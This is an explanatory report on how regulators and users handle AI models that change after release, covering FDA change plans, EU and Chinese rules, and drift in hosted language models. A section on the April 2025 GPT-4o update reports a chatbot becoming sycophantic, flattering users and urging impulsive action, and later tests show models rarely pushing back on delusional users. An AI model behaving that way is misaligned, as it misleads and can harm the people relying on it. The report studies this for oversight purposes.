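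The maker has to foresee the repair but often does not need to foresee the cause. Retraining on recent records can correct for older patients, a resistant strain or a new treatment, provided that the model's existing inputs still carry enough information. For example, a plan that allowed retraining on recent calls would have covered the call centre reorganisation described earlier without mentioning it.

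Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers obtain FDA clearance, compares a plan with test-driven development in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Programmers using this method write the tests first and then the code to pass them. Similarly, a regulator can authorise a model that does not yet exist by reviewing the conditions the model must satisfy.

The reply works less well if drift undermines the conditions. Suppose hospitals adopt a new definition of infection that includes milder cases. The maker can retrain on the new labels, but a requirement of 80% sensitivity now refers to a different group of patients and may be too strict or too lenient. If a new blood test becomes the best early sign of infection, the model needs an input that the plan excludes. And if an epidemic changes the wards within a week, the maker cannot replace the model in time under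 a plan that requires three months of test data.

A broader plan would cover more of these cases, but the regulator would have to judge more combinations of changes in advance. IMDRF suggests keeping the number of changes small enough to review properly. It also suggests that a maker worried about delaying its launch could submit the plan with its first change after approval instead of with the original application. Waiting would also help with a drifting model, because the maker would know from use in hospitals which inputs and patient groups had changed.

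The delay matters because plans take work to prepare. If a plan costs $300,000 and replaces submissions that would have cost $100,000 each, the maker breaks even only at the third release. Plans therefore make the most sense for changes the maker expects to repeat, such as annual retraining. An ordinary submission may be cheaper for a product that will probably need one unusual update.

### Generative devices and changes made by a supplier

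A retraining plan depends on the maker controlling when the model changes. Many makers of generative AI products, which produce text or other open-ended output, lack that control because they use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and may update on its own schedule.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers for the approaches the paper discusses.

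Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists three sources of change: the maker's own updates and retraining, the model's ongoing evolution, and updates by the foundation model's developer. The FDA is considering controls that range from a record in the maker's quality system to authorisation before the change, with a PCCP as one option in between. The agency also asked how makers could detect a supplier's update that affects safety, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

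One proposal would let foundation model developers give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. According to Innolitics, this information could include a commitment to announce updates. Participation would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information. The device maker would remain responsible for the final product. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA wants to evaluate the device as users will encounter it, not the foundation model alone.

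The FDA would base the amount of evidence it requires on a device's risk. Its framework judges risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics explains that advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high, even though both are only information. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much testing or change control each level of risk would require.

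A maker can reduce the problem by keeping the generative part away from the medical decision. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational program built around a fixed protocol. If the supplier's model changes, the program may phrase its questions differently and may misunderstand more or fewer answers, but the protocol still determines what follows from each answer. Because only part of the product is locked, the maker still has to test the conversation after an update.

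### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The FDA also asked whether it should accept greater uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The proposed checks include repeating the approval tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for drift.

Repeating the same tests every night, as Innolitics proposed, is a good way to catch a supplier's unannounced update. But a fixed set of questions tests the changed model only on old cases, so it cannot show whether the right answers have changed. In the notation used earlier, it estimates R₀(f_t), the risk of today's model on the original distribution, while patients face R_t(f_t). A device could score perfectly every night while recommending a treatment that doctors abandoned six months ago. The maker would also have to keep the answer key current.

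Clinician review can detect both kinds of change, but rare harm takes time to find. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 consultations. Clinicians who review 200 consultations a month will see one such answer every five months on average. If the device handles 20,000 consultations a month, it will give about 100 dangerous answers in those five months. Reviewing the cases that look riskiest would probably find the fault sooner, though it would miss errors that look harmless.

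Innolitics strongly supports shifting the burden from testing before approval to monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch covers only one version and one test population, while monitoring reveals failures that nobody predicted. It adds that early studies can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The shift would benefit makers financially, including Innolitics' own clients, but patients would bear more of the risk while the evidence accumulated. The argument is most convincing for devices whose errors cause little harm and are discovered quickly.

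In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI devices from review before sale, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, among other reasons (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a comment on a law firm's blog, adds that the FDA has accepted this kind of exchange in guidance before but has been reluctant to use it in practice.

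Lenz also identifies a gap in the existing quality rules. A design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative device may perform differently without any distinct modification. The same gap affects ordinary locked models. If the patients change but the parameters do not, no design change triggers a new test, even though the model's risk may have doubled.

### Disagreement over the FDA's questions

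The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports requiring more evidence for riskier devices but wants clear criteria for placing a device in the framework. Without them, it fears that makers will design products around category boundaries and that a small difference in description could bring a much heavier regulatory burden.

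The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to the FDA's idea of assessing a device's general competence, which the agency modelled on how doctors qualify. For example, a maker would test whether the device gathers the relevant information and recognises when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests would suit a change plan, because the maker could repeat them after an update and compare the results task by task. They could still miss failures on tasks that nobody had listed, and listing every task is harder when users can ask anything.

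Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who has to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is reasonable for a maker's update, which a hospital may not know about. But the maker cannot detect local drift, such as one hospital starting to admit sicker patients, unless the hospital shares data, so neither can monitor the device properly alone.

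Industry groups had already resisted broad monitoring duties when responding to an earlier FDA request. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. It preferred to rely on existing quality rules, which Lenz thinks may need updating. CTA, the Consumer Technology Association, had separately warned that forcing generative AI into "static, deterministic molds" could slow safety updates and other improvements.

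The American College of Radiology (ACR) would accept updates, but it argued in another comment to the FDA that each new model version needs a fresh assessment and an entry in the monitoring database. If a hospital's alarm rate jumps in March, the hospital can then check whether the version changed that month. The ACR also runs a national registry that compares a model's local results with national ones. This could help to separate a faulty update from a change in one hospital's patients, since a fault that appeared everywhere on the release date would point to the update.

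### China's test of significance

China's medical device regulator classes software updates as minor or major. Makers can handle minor updates under their own quality systems, but must apply to change the product's registration for major ones. For AI devices, a new algorithm usually counts as major. Retraining the same algorithm on more data counts as major if it produces a statistically significant change in measured performance.

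Under this approach, the maker retrains first and then finds out which rule applies, whereas a PCCP requires it to predict which updates it will need. But a clear improvement can trigger a review, as can a clear loss, so patients may have to wait longest for the most useful updates. A PCCP for the infection model would allow the maker to release an improvement of any size within the authorised limits.

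The result of a significance test also depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, and the maker measures each version on a separate group of infected patients. The 5-point difference is not significant at the usual 5% level with 200 patients in each group, but it clearly is with 2,000. If a regulator did not set a minimum sample size, a maker with a small test set could classify a harmful update as minor. By contrast, an acceptance criterion based on a lower confidence bound is harder to pass with a small test set.

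### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to many sectors, including recruitment, credit and medical devices. Before selling a system in one of its high-risk categories, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

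The exemption resembles a PCCP and expressly covers adaptive models. Scheduled retraining can also qualify, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. An update that changes the system's intended purpose requires a new assessment if the provider did not plan for it.

However, an outside body may never have reviewed the plan. Providers themselves assess many high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. They also set the limits on future changes and decide whether a system has stayed within them, though the authorities can investigate later. For a medical device that already needs an independent assessment, the Act uses the existing device procedure. The level of assurance behind the exemption can therefore differ considerably between systems.

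Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of the feedback loops described earlier, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. The wording best fits adaptive models, but a provider that locks each version and retrains once a year can face the same loops.

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

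### Static models in medicine factories and aircraft

European rules for manufacturing medicines are moving in a more restrictive direction. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice. The annex would cover AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example might be a camera system that rejects cracked vials.

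The draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. In critical applications, it excludes generative AI and models that learn during use. Taken literally, the requirement that models be deterministic demands more than fixed parameters, since rounding and batching can change the output of a locked model.

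A factory could still replace a static model with a retrained one. The draft places the model under change control, so the manufacturer must assess whether a change to the model, the system or the process requires a new test, and justify any decision not to test. It also calls for manufacturers to monitor whether inputs still resemble the test data. This monitoring would detect a new type of glass that looks different to the camera, but not a change in which marks count as defects if the images stayed the same.

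The European Medicines Agency reopened the question of static and deterministic models in June 2026, so the draft restriction may change.

Aviation regulators have started from a similar position. The 2024 edition of the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze. An airline could not use that guidance to justify a landing aid that adjusted its own parameters after each flight, but the developer could seek approval for a newly trained version.

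### Why the sectors differ

Part of the difference comes from how much control the owner has over the model's surroundings. A medicine manufacturer can fix the lighting, clean the camera and reject an unusual batch of glass. If the inputs drift, it can often restore the process to its tested state without changing the model. A hospital cannot bring back last year's mix of patients or stop a virus from changing, so permanently locking a model does more harm there.

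The severity of a single failure also matters. For the most catastrophic failures of large aircraft, regulators set a target of about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Regulators therefore rely on close examination of the design, and an adaptive model could invalidate that examination on its next flight. Less critical functions have less demanding targets, so regulators may accept learning in operation there first.

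Medical regulators can tolerate more change partly because a doctor often reviews the output and hospitals can measure many errors within days or weeks. Some products lack one of these safeguards. If a model predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within ten years, hospitals may wait years to learn whether it was right, and when a chatbot advises patients directly, no doctor checks each answer. The case for strictly locking each version of such devices is closer to the case in aviation, even though they have the same regulator as other medical devices.

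## How does the problem appear in large language models?

As the FDA recognised in its paper on generative devices, a company that builds a product on a hosted language model usually doesn't decide when that model changes, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The company's software sends text to an internet address, called an endpoint, and gets text back. The company never holds the model's parameters, or weights, so it cannot hash, archive or retrain them. The provider also decides when to withdraw a version.

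### A lock with an expiry date

Providers offer a partial lock through snapshots. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a snapshot's name stay fixed and that an updated version gets a new name. Other names are aliases, which move to a newer version when one comes out. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. Customers can't always tell from a name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Neither claude-sonnet-4-5 nor claude-sonnet-4-6 contains a date, but the first was an alias and the second is a snapshot.

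Snapshots also end. The table gives four examples from the providers' current documentation.

| Model name | Date of version | Notice | End | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | They fail |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | They fail |
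| gemini-3.7-flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | They go to gemini-3.8-flash |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for retiring publicly released models. OpenAI sets six months for most models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Its table lists only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so customers probably shouldn't count on six. The maker of the infection model in the previous section needed three months to collect each test set, so with 60 days' notice it would have to start testing a replacement before the retirement was announced.

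When requests fail, the customer's product stops working, but somebody notices. Eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google redirected requests for it to another model, so a customer who missed the announcement would have had a product that still worked but ran on an untested model. Redirection is probably the better outcome for a shopping assistant, but it defeats the purpose of locking the model in a medical device.

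Once a model is retired, investigators also can't repeat an audit, because they can no longer run the version that gave a harmful answer. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime.

Customers have limited control over updates too. Some providers let them fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but OpenAI retires each fine-tuned version together with its base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers who want to keep a model unchanged indefinitely can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on their own machines.

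### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of a hosted model changing, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first results, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

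In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the change was mainly in the model's default answer. They explain that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular and much cheaper fine-tuning changes its behaviour.

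Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. Accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% for the March version of GPT-4 to 51.1% for the June version, which called about 99% of the numbers composite. Always guessing "prime" would score 50% on this set, so the March result seems to conflict with the criticism, but the choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the composites in the tested range have such a factor. The March version could spot easy cases, such as multiples of 2 and 5, when it wrote out its steps. The June version skipped the steps even though the prompt asked for them, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

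A change in how a model formats its answers can damage a customer's product as much as a loss of ability. In a programming test, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so the output no longer ran without editing. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test counted an attempt to be more helpful as a failure, but software that expected bare code would still have failed. The direction of change was also hard to predict, since GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the prime-number test over the same three months.

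Some disagreement between versions is random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated a question to a single version, its answers differed at most 7.0% of the time. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, far more than chance would explain.

### Newer measurements

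Upgrades still cause negative flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. Moving back to Llama 3, as a customer might to save money, lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements. A different prompt produced much higher losses in nearly every model family, so customers need to measure flips with the prompts they use.

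Averages can hide a large loss in one kind of behaviour. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that most model families improved with each generation, but that GPT-5 became much worse at holding back advice in emotional-support conversations. Small tests can also mislead. An early draft of the paper reported a similar loss in Claude Opus 4.7, based on only four scenarios shared with its predecessor, but rerunning both models on the same 30 scenarios showed an improvement.

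Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to explain when its name stays the same. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes three sudden, lasting shifts in models' answers to election questions. One coincided with GPT-4o's switch from its May snapshot to its August snapshot. The researchers could not say for certain what caused the other two.

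In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and research assistants graded each reply. When the team tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. Each condition had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately, so the size of the change is uncertain.

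The team also found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as through the API that researchers normally use, although OpenAI offers that API endpoint for evaluating the chat model. Researchers who test the model through one route may therefore learn little about the responses people get through the other.

Customers can watch for such changes cheaply if the provider reveals the model's probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the method compares averages over two periods:

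S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for two older methods.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models hosted by third parties, so published weights do not guarantee a stable service. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate for all providers would have produced about six. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's snapshots stayed fixed. However, the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two hosting companies that replied to the researchers'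 questions would not give details.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway revealed probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes from the output text alone. It uses prompts on which two answers are almost tied, so even a tiny change in the model can change which one it gives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who use a chatbot directly usually get the provider's latest version without choosing it. In a commentary, the software developer Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch, all under the same name.

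OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

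The fault came from fine-tuning, in which providers reward a chat model for answers that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary of the company's account, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This is a feedback loop like those in hospitals, but the training data was distorted by users' approval rather than patients' treatment.

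Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results. It had no specific test for sycophancy. The A/B tests were probably a poor safeguard because people tend to like flattery. A staged rollout would have had the same weakness if OpenAI had judged each stage by user approval.

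OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when its metrics are good, and it introduced an "alpha" phase for testing updates before launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions. Reversing the update was much easier than in the CrowdStrike case, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers and no customer's machine needed repair.

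The rollback removed one bad update but did not end the problem. Kirgis and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the chat window. ChatGPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, and even ChatGPT-5 rarely pushed back against the user.

### Fixed weights and ageing knowledge

A fixed snapshot of a model still goes out of date because its training data stop at a cut-off date. The last months before that date are often thinly covered, since people keep writing about events long after they happen. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025 but that its knowledge was most reliable only up to January 2025. That reliable knowledge was 22 months old when Anthropic retired the model.

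Much of this ageing is concept drift in the narrow sense. The question "Who is the finance minister?" stays the same after an election, but the right answer changes. The usual remedy is for software to search the web or a collection of documents for newer text and add the most relevant passages to the prompt. OpenAI describes three common ways of finding them: a keyword search, a database query, and a semantic search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning even if the words differ. Memory works similarly for individual users. The software stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts.

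In Widmer and Kubat's terms, the retrieved text supplies the hidden context. Once the input includes this week's list of ministers, the input again determines the right answer, and the model can give that answer with its old weights. This method of correction needs no training, takes effect as soon as somebody updates the list, and is easy to undo. It fails if the search finds the wrong passage, or if the model ignores the passage and answers from its training.

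Retrieval and memory also undo part of the lock. If c_t is the text that the software adds on date t, the model's output changes from f(x) to

f(x, c_t)

The function f is still fixed, but the same question to the same snapshot can now get different answers on different days or for different customers. Kirgis and colleagues ran every test in ChatGPT's temporary mode so that earlier conversations would not affect later ones.

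Anyone who can edit the added text can change the system's behaviour without touching the weights. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. A signature on the weights would have stayed valid in all three, so checking it would not have revealed the changes. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

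A hospital could restore the full lock by freezing the documents as well, but then the model's answers would go out of date again. It could instead release the document collection in numbered versions, as it would a model, and rerun its tests before each release. For audits, it would also have to store the exact text the model received with each question. This approach is practical for a few hundred treatment guidelines, but not for the open web.

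### Models that keep learning

Retrieved text has to fit into the prompt, and the model has to process it again for every request. Researchers are therefore also trying to put new knowledge into the weights after deployment, but catastrophic forgetting is still the main obstacle.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material from a new passage and then fine-tune itself on that material. Afterwards, without access to the passage, it correctly answered 47.0% of questions about it, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But as the model fine-tuned itself on a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined.

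Changing fewer weights can reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each token. They updated only the slots that were much more active on the new facts than on ordinary text. Scores on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights. All three methods learned the new facts about equally well.

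The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, caused less forgetting than training on examples written by others, even when both reached the same performance on the new task. Forgetting was closely related to how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. An owner could measure that distance without the old training data, which customers and hospitals rarely have.

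These experiments used much smaller models than the leading hosted ones. An 11% loss would still be serious if it happened with every update. If a hosted model shared by many customers learned from their conversations, one hospital's data could also change the answers at every other hospital. Giving each customer a separate copy that learns would avoid this, but each copy would need its own test.
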